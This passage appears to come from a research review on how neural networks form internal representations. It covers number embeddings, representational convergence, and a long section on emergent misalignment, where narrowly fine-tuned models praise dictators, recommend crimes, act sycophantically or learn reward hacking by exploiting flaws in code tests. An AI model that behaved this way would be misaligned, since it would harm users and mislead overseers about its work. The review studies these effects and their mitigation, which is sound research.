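| B = 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| B = 3 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | 0.25 | 18 |

The averages for even and odd numbers differ by 1 in both rows, so the spike at period 2 is the same. In the first row, a threshold at 0.7 separates the classes perfectly. In the second, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and no threshold classifies more than six of the ten correctly. As more numbers are added, the best possible accuracy approaches chance.

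A spike is still necessary for the probes that Fu and colleagues used. Without power at these frequencies, the class averages coincide, so logistic regression has its lowest loss when all its weights are zero. Their theorem extends this requirement to every linear classifier, which is slightly too strong. For example, if one class has the values 0, 0, 3 and the other has 1, 1, 1, the averages are equal, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six values correctly.

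Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction v in which the classes differ a lot and vary little. The best it can do is

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

For the last digit, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The LSTM's averages for different last digits were far apart, but mostly in directions where numbers with the same last digit also differed widely.

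### Which properties of the text matter

Fu and colleagues then retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text. The spikes hardly changed, but the probe's score did.

| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None (1,024 tokens of context) | 85.4% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
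| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random | Chance |

The random replacement preserved how often each number appeared and destroyed everything else. These frequencies alone therefore produce the spikes, but they don't make the last digit readable.

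In one version, the researchers replaced each text's numbers with an unbroken run of numbers from other documents. This kept sequences such as "1, 2, 3" but broke the link between numbers and the words around them. The large drop shows that those words help. Prices, years and page numbers probably have different typical endings.

Fu and colleagues divided the text into segments and blocked attention between them to limit how many numbers were visible together. Scores fell, which suggests that the model also learns from numbers that appear near each other. But shorter segments also contain less of the surrounding text, so the lost context may account for some of the drop.

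Even with only one number visible at a time, the transformer scored higher than word2vec vectors trained on the full text (29.3%). A language model therefore learns more from the words around a number than word2vec does.

The transformer trained on the original text scored 96.1% for even versus odd, 63.5% for n mod 5 and 34.9% for n mod 4, but was near chance for n mod 3, 7 and 9. Although the last digit determines n mod 5, a linear probe can find n mod 5 harder to read than the digit itself, because it has to recognise numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 8 with the same weighted sum. A probe for the last digit can use a separate sum for each.

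### Architecture and optimizer

Some recurrent networks can learn the last digit, even though the LSTM failed to. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two newer designs, scored 78% and 77%. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised its scores to 85% for even versus odd and 39% for the last digit.

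This is good evidence that residual connections matter, because the two twelve-layer LSTMs differed only in whether they had them. The comparison with the transformer is harder to interpret. The LSTM had no normalisation layers and 101 million weights outside its embeddings, compared with the transformer's 189 million. It may also have learned less about language in general, because training on the same text doesn't guarantee equally good predictions.

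Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with a newer one called Muon, and found that the optimizer's effect depended on the architecture. The table shows κ for the last digit.

| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1% | 85.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7% | 77.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1% | 76.7% |

In the Muon runs, Muon updated only the matrices inside the layers, and AdamW still updated the embeddings. Muon must therefore have influenced the number embeddings indirectly, through what the rest of the network learned.

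These differences may shrink with more training. In eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, including two from the Mamba family, probes scored at least 98% for n mod 2, 5 and 10. The models still differed on properties that ordinary text supports less. For n mod 3, probes scored at chance on GPT-2 and 99.8% on Llama-3-8B. For n mod 7, they did well only on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, where they scored 84.4%.

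### How the tokenizer changes addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. For example, in 457,812 + 261,950, the last groups add up to 1,762, so the model has to output 762 and carry 1. The next output is 457 + 261 + 1 = 719. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, and since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, remainders after division by these numbers are useful intermediate results. The embeddings also served as output vectors, so the task shaped them directly. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed clear spikes and nearly perfect probe scores.

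When all the numbers and sums were below 1,000, each was a single token and no sum wrapped around, so the examples fit addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 equally well. Probe scores stayed near chance, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to solve new sums, but another never did.

This comparison changes more than the tokenizer, because there are only about 500,000 sums below 1,000 and the model was trained on each about 1,000 times. A second, fairer comparison used six-digit addition throughout. Three-digit tokens again produced the periodic structure, while a tokenizer that made most six-digit numbers single tokens did not. However, the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, so each one appears much less often in training.

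The number base also matters. Training on addition in base 15 made n mod 3, 5 and 15 readable instead of n mod 2, 5 and 10, but training in base 16 produced nothing above chance. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 10 and 15 are each a product of two different primes, which lets the model split the task into smaller independent ones, while 16 is a power of 2. This may be right, but even in base 16, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each of the two numbers is odd or even, and it isn't obvious why the model would fail to use that.

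### Traces of training order

The order of the training text can also affect a model's internal representations. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They gave each person a made-up name so that the model couldn't use facts learned in pretraining. The sets differed only in the people they covered, and they trained the model on each one for five epochs.

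Afterwards, the researchers asked the model about each person in a question format it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, and averaged the activations for each set. In a two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training.

The horizontal axis of this projection was the average difference between the first and sixth sets, so those two were bound to appear far apart. The axis didn't have to put the other four in order, and it was chosen without using two of the four runs in the plot. The straightness is less significant, because the averages don't lie on a line in the full activation space and another projection shows a slight curve.

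A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy, even for people not used to train the probe. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. When the six sets were mixed from the start, the probe did no better than chance, so the training order must be the cause. Activation size, loss and the model's confidence didn't fully explain the result.

The line mainly reflects how recently the model saw a set. Training on an earlier set again moved that set's average to the recent end. But going through a set fifteen times instead of five also moved its average in that direction, so the line partly reflects the amount of training.

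Recency can't be the whole explanation either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues continued training for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together. By then the model had seen every set equally recently, and the loss didn't reward keeping them apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does no harm. If so, the line is a vestigial structure of the kind Saphra warned about.

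Developers usually mix pretraining text much more thoroughly than this, so its order may leave weaker traces. The study did not vary the order of the pretraining text.

### Equal loss, different computation

The training text, loss and architecture don't fully determine a model's internal structure. The simplest reason is that some changes inside a network cancel out and leave its predictions the same. Rotating the residual stream is one example. Another is multiplying one layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and including $A^{-1}$ in the next layer's weights. In a network that permits this, $A$ could stretch one axis tenfold and turn a circle of months into a long, thin ellipse. The predictions alone can't explain why the circle is round, so something else in training, such as weight decay, has to favour that shape.

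A change of this kind leaves the calculation essentially the same. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues focus more on networks that reach the same loss by different methods. They use singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, to explain which method training is more likely to produce.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates it with each training example. Let u be a setting with a locally minimal loss, and let $Z_n$ be the total weight that the learner gives to u and its neighbours after n examples, before rescaling to make the probabilities add up to 1. Then, approximately,

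$$-\log Z_n \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

where ℓ(u) is the average loss per example and λ(u) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low when many nearby settings do almost equally well. For instance, with two weights a and b, the loss a² + b² has a coefficient of 1. The loss a² has a coefficient of only 1/2, because b can take any value.

The learner favors the solution with the lower total. Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but a coefficient lower by 5. After 1,000 examples, the complex solution's lower loss has reduced its total by 10 relative to the simple one, but its higher coefficient has added 34.5, so the learner strongly favors the simple solution. The totals are equal at about 4,170 examples, and by 10,000 the complex solution's total is much lower. If the losses are exactly equal, the simple solution keeps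 the lower total however many examples are added.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study of transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a general solution, then moved towards a more complex one that relied on memorised rules. This resembles the predicted switch, with training steps in place of examples. But gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, and the formula gives only the probability of each solution. It doesn't predict what the solutions are or how they will behave on new inputs.

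### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks with the same outputs but very different internals. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by calculating each pixel's colour from its position. The site made random changes to the network, and visitors chose the results they liked as parents of the next generation. One of these lineages led to a picture of a skull.

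Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same design, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the first network's colour at every pixel. The two networks' skull images look identical. Each network's only input is a position, so each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, and the whole calculation is visible.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the trained network, neurons showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Varying single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or closed one of its eyes, while varying weights in the trained network distorted the picture. The researchers found similar differences with two other pictures, with a different nonlinear function,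 and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

A fractured entangled representation is disorderly in two ways. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. One hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, including in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms, describing two representations that agree on all observed data but disagree after an intervention.

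The skull example shows clearly that outputs don't determine internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about what causes disorder, because the two networks differ in several ways. The first grew from a simpler network, had no fixed target, and depended on visitors' choices over many generations. Those visitors may also have favoured networks whose random changes produced interesting pictures, which would have selected for the kind of order that Kumar and colleagues found. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself, and they expect similar problems with other methods that pursue a single goal.

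In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) recreated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors. The results were mostly less varied than the human ones. The study doesn't test the hypothesis, because Earle and colleagues wanted to recreate the conditions of the search, not the quality of the networks' representations.

These networks are very different from language models. The skull network learns the correct output for every possible input, so it never has to generalise. A language model constantly has to predict new text, and a single mechanism that works in many contexts should help it do that.

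Kumar and colleagues report that in three out of three attempts, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. This behaviour could mean that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for counting different things, or that one mechanism received a less accurate input for the birds. To find out, researchers could disable the components that a model uses to count pencils and check whether it can still count geese.

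### Do different models converge anyway?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that different models have much in common. They found that as vision and language models get larger, the models increasingly treat the same inputs as similar. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

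One way to measure this uses pictures with captions. For each pair, researchers find the ten pictures that the vision model places closest and the ten captions that the language model places closest, then count how many pairs appear in both lists. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities at once. If $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the two models' tables of dot products between inputs, after subtracting the average activation, then

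$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_A, K_B\rangle}{\lVert K_A\rVert\,\lVert K_B\rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Both measures can be above zero by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike even when unrelated. For k neighbours among n inputs, the chance level of neighbour overlap is only k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

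To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and recalculated the best match each time. They then measured how far the real score exceeded a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely reach:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.4, the correction lowers a raw score of 0.5 to 0.17. It also lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

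Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute half of this conclusion. They show that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed middle or final layers, the corrected CKA still rose with the language model's size. Whether the overall geometry converges is therefore an open question.

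They also re-examine two other challenges:

- *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement about neighbours collapses when the set of inputs is much larger. Shi and colleagues trace at least part of this to the test. The ten nearest of 1,000 inputs are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, which requires agreement about much finer differences. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set, agreement stayed nearly stable.
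- *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also converge on a global structure, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared simply joined an input to its nearest neighbour. The measure therefore adds little to the evidence about neighbours.

None of these measures separates the similarity models gained in training from the similarity they had before it. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. A high score can therefore come from similar architectures and identical inputs. The paper also found that trained models were much more alike in earlier layers (0.875) than in later ones (0.274), which are closer to the output.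 These scores are not corrected for chance similarity, but inflation by chance would not easily explain such a large drop within the same models.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) gave ten transformer and recurrent models the same texts and measured the distances between each model's predictions for different texts. The models' rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations.

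Picozzi also trained three kinds of network on pairs of artificial languages with the same token frequencies. Changing the language changed the distances between predictions, while changing the architecture hardly affected them. This clearly shows that the data determine the structure of the outputs, but it is largely expected, because networks that predict the same language accurately must make similar predictions. The result doesn't extend to activations, which can differ between networks with identical outputs.

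Some agreement between models does seem to extend to their internal representations. In Picozzi's tests, a linear probe that sorted texts into eight categories was 72% accurate on the model it was trained on and 66% accurate on others, while chance accuracy was 12.5%. The final activations of two language models also partly matched the geometry of a vision model trained without text (correlation 0.39). Most of that match remained after Picozzi controlled for how often words co-occur.

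The Platonic hypothesis predicts shared structure between text and images, but the source of that structure is still unclear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that researchers in 2026 had no consensus on what models are converging towards. It could be the physical world or people's habits, since people choose both what to write about and what to photograph. Comparing models trained on text with models trained on data that people didn't select, such as continuous recordings from fixed cameras, would help separate these explanations.

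## Why does fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour change others?

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer goes against what the developers want, for instance because it is harmful.

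As Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Rates from different sets of questions therefore aren't comparable. In most studies, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text.

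When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. The two versions differed in what they implied about why the assistant was writing the code.

### Characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, from doctors to film villains. To predict what each will say next, a model has to track the speaker's character. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining gives models persona features, which encode traits such as cruelty or sarcasm, and that fine-tuning strengthens some of these features.

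*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes one explanation, the persona selection model of Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Malicious characters are more likely than a competent assistant to write insecure code, so training on such code shifts the Assistant towards them.

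This would explain why the change is so broad. If every training example gives bad medical advice, strengthening a "malicious" feature makes all of them more probable. Restricting the change to medicine would require the model to also learn when to apply it, and wouldn't lower the loss further, because the examples cover no other subject.

### Steering persona features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this explanation on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a comparison model on good answers from the same field. The models trained on harmful answers had misalignment rates of 17–35% on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, compared with at most 0.4% for those trained on good answers.

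They then gave both models the same 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to measure how strongly each feature was active. The shift in feature i is

$$\Delta_i = \bar a_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{good}}$$

where each $\bar a_i$ is the feature's average strength over tokens and prompts. Subtracting the comparison model removes changes that any training on medical text would cause. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) became stronger. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. However, most of the features with the largest shifts had no obvious connection to alignment.

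Vetter and colleagues used the features' descriptions to choose 25 to 39 candidates per model, then steered the well-behaved models along each one. About a fifth of the candidates produced misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering along it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than fine-tuning did.

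Features picked at random from the 200 with the largest shifts had almost no effect. In three of the models, their best coherent misalignment rates averaged 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the chosen features. These averages are a fairer comparison than the 62%, which is the best result from 29 features in one model.

Steering also reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B, where strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. This doesn't mean that a weakening of that feature caused the misalignment, since it seems unlikely that a loss of polite hedging made the model recommend crimes. The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning also didn't predict how much misalignment steering along it would cause. Vetter and colleagues showed that fine-tuning strengthens persona features and that some of these can cause misalignment, but they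 didn't show how much of the fine-tuned models' misalignment comes from each.

### From features back to web pages

To find out where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the features that caused misalignment. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abuse. The sarcasm features activated on mocking text about all kinds of subjects.

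If such documents gave rise to the features, training on them might strengthen the features again and produce misalignment. Training on the top 1,000 documents for a feature did strengthen it in 21 of 23 cases, but attempts to produce misalignment mostly failed. For three features, Vetter and colleagues rewrote the documents as answers to suitable questions, keeping their content and tone. Training on these produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent.

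They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, up to 10.4% of a model's answers were misaligned, and fewer than 10% were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs inspired by random documents led to 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the form or the wording. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might connect an existing character to the assistant's role. If so, clear examples of an assistant behaving badly would cause more misalignment than stories about villains.

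The ranking also can't show that these documents created the features, because the models' actual pretraining data are not public and a document can activate a feature strongly without having helped to form it. Testing whether they did would require pretraining a model without such documents.

### Removing a whole subspace

Nadaf looked for the relevant structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He took answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and had the model read each one twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The answer's words were identical both times, so differences between the activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. For each of four fields, including medicine and code, he defined a persona subspace by the four leading directions of these differences.

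If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces of k dimensions, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V\rVert^2$$

Overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average overlap between fields was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. A similar comparison of formal and casual styles gave a higher overlap, 0.80, so a large overlap isn't unique to character. But only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

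Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate from zero to 45.4% at the highest strength that kept answers coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

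These effects are strong, but the removal also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The rate of bad advice in the model's training field fell from about 90% to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the subspace is specific to broad misalignment or whether the model needs it to portray any bad character. The random subspace was also a weak comparison, because it probably carried much less of the model's ordinary activity. Removing the persona subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment, so either the finished model has other ways to produce it or removal works less well at that stage.

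All the results come from one model, which had already been through post-training. Whether the subspace formed in pretraining or later is still unknown.

### Overlapping features and blurred characters

Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment through superposition. As Vetter and colleagues summarise it, data are more likely to cause misalignment when they activate features whose directions lie close to those of toxic features. Strengthening a feature for bad medical advice would then also raise the readout of a nearby feature for cruelty through interference, without any inference about character. However, this explanation is hard to separate from the one based on character, because correlated features tend to end up close together when dimensions are limited. The features for harmful advice and cruelty could be close because the same characters show both.

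Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They asked models to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality, ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, both kinds of training made answers to repeated questions less consistent, but insecure code had the larger effect.

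They also measured how many directions the activations for different characters occupy in one of the models, Qwen3-235B. If the principal components have variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three components with variances of 2, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 2. In the last layer, training on insecure code reduced the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Moving every character the same distance in an "evil" direction would leave the ratio unchanged, so a uniform shift can't fully explain the reduction. Averaged over all layers, though, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point, and each was run only once.

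The questionnaires provide better evidence against a simple switch of character. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when they played toxic characters, but models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. Costa and Vicente don't rule out a darker Assistant, which could occur together with blurred characters.

### Spreading from one prompt to another

Unintended changes can also spread between system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. In 2026, OpenAI reported that rewarding creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona had led its chatbot to mention goblins outside that persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have a default persona, which influences answers under every prompt, and local personas, which particular prompts bring out. If so, training under a prompt close to the default should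 change behaviour under every prompt.

To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. They measured how narrowly each behaviour stayed with its training prompt:

$$\text{narrowness} = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts})$$

where B is how often the model shows the behaviour. For each prompt, they also averaged the untrained model's activations over 10,000 web texts and measured the distance to the average with no system prompt. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

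Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly. They first taught a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "Playful Mentor" system prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained the behaviours under the Playful Mentor prompt. The reward-hacking task taught models to exploit flaws in how their code was tested. The table gives the narrowness in percentage points.

| First stage | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
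|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful made to match the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful made to match an "Amnesiac" prompt | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| "Echo" made to match "Amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Moving the prompt closest to the default made all three behaviours spread most. In the last row, the first stage involved neither the Playful prompt nor the default, yet sycophancy still became less narrow, so extra training of any kind probably explains part of that change. The effect on goblins was fairly small.

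The hypothesis also suggests a way to stop a behaviour from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the original and current models' predictions for input x, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them 56% of the time under that prompt and 39% of the time under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61% and 4.5%.

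### Predicting transfer between subjects

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that how often a behaviour appears in the training subject predicts how often it appears in another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers with many different settings. For each pair of subjects, the two rates roughly followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

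where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, with α = −1 and β = 0.6, unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would go with unsafe answers to 16% of questions about home repairs, and 90% would go with 41%.

The same line fitted different models and settings well, with an R² of at least 0.9 for the 14 main pairs of subjects. It was less reliable at predicting models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so these changes reduced the spread to other subjects mainly by weakening the trained behaviour itself.

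Training only the last three layers made the line less steep for unsafe answers in all ten pairs of subjects. In the example, lowering β to 0.4 while keeping α the same would reduce the 41% to 31% but leave the 16% unchanged. The advantage therefore appears only once the model has learned the behaviour well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely.

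Steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers, but the effects of training spread most from the earliest ones. Persona features may therefore not explain everything, because if they did, the effects of training might be expected to spread most from the layers where steering is strongest. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that changing an early layer alters the input to everything after it, including the persona features in the middle layers.

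Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, are more optimistic about ending training early. They found that misalignment appeared after models had nearly finished learning the task, and that stopping before then eliminated it while preserving an average of 93% of task performance. This seems to conflict with the shared line, but they also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task in medical training. The medical task already involves giving harmful advice, which is very different from writing insecure code.

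Some apparent effects of narrow fine-tuning come from how they are measured. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on harmful data and then on safe data. The models seemed to recover very quickly, but most of this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length. They also found that changes in the fine-tuned weights that others had linked to misalignment didn't consistently track behaviour. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in Rao and colleagues' own safe data, so it casts doubt on the recovery more than on the original misalignment.

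### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment can also arise from reinforcement learning when the reward is badly designed. But reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may change a model's activations differently. Dan Shi, Zhuowen Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same models on the same reasoning problems with each method. In Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 40% to about 70%. Accuracy on a test of common sense fell from 78% to 30% after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 76% after reinforcement learning.

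To compare features, they trained a crosscoder on the original and fine-tuned models together. A feature's relative size in the fine-tuned model is

$$\frac{\lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\text{original}}\rVert + \lVert d^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

where each d is the feature's direction in that model, with its length measured by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. A score of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, and 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has it. Most features were near 0.5 with both methods. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

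Dan Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that only it answered correctly. Disabling these features made that model worse at several tasks, and strengthening them in the original model improved its performance. Some of them might help with formatting answers rather than with reasoning, since a base model can fail a test by not following its format.

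The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises this difference. Training on text to which the model already assigns high probability should change the model less. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would show how much of the difference in results comes from the source of the answers.

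Other findings are harder to fit into a simple contrast. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports stronger and more varied activity in the connections between a model's parts after reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had weaker or inconsistent effects. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists studies with conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing solutions more likely, and on whether supervised fine-tuning generalises worse.

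Preference data can teach unintended behaviours too. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that runs the data through a model before training and checks which of the model's internal concepts the data would promote. Goodfire, which sells a product based on the method, reports that it predicted with an R² of 0.9 what DPO would strengthen. Using the method on a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs, Goodfire found that many preferred answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. Training on the dataset made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Correcting the data prevented this, but corrections only partly removed some other problems, such as invented web links.

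### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If harmful examples change a model because they suggest a bad character, giving the model another explanation for them should reduce the effect. Inoculation prompting does this by adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when people use the model. For example, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the instruction "You write every response in ALL CAPS" when the aim is to teach a model French from answers written in capitals. Because the instruction already makes capitals likely, training puts less pressure on the model to use them by default.

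If this explanation is right, instructions should work better when they already produce the behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence of this correlation, and reports that many inoculation prompts for emergent misalignment fail to make the original model misbehave. Asking it to play a "villainous and wicked" adviser worked better than milder wording. Nadaf also found that the first step of training moved the model less towards misaligned answers when an inoculation prompt was used, while a scrambled version of the prompt had little effect. He did not check whether the difference lasted to the end of training.

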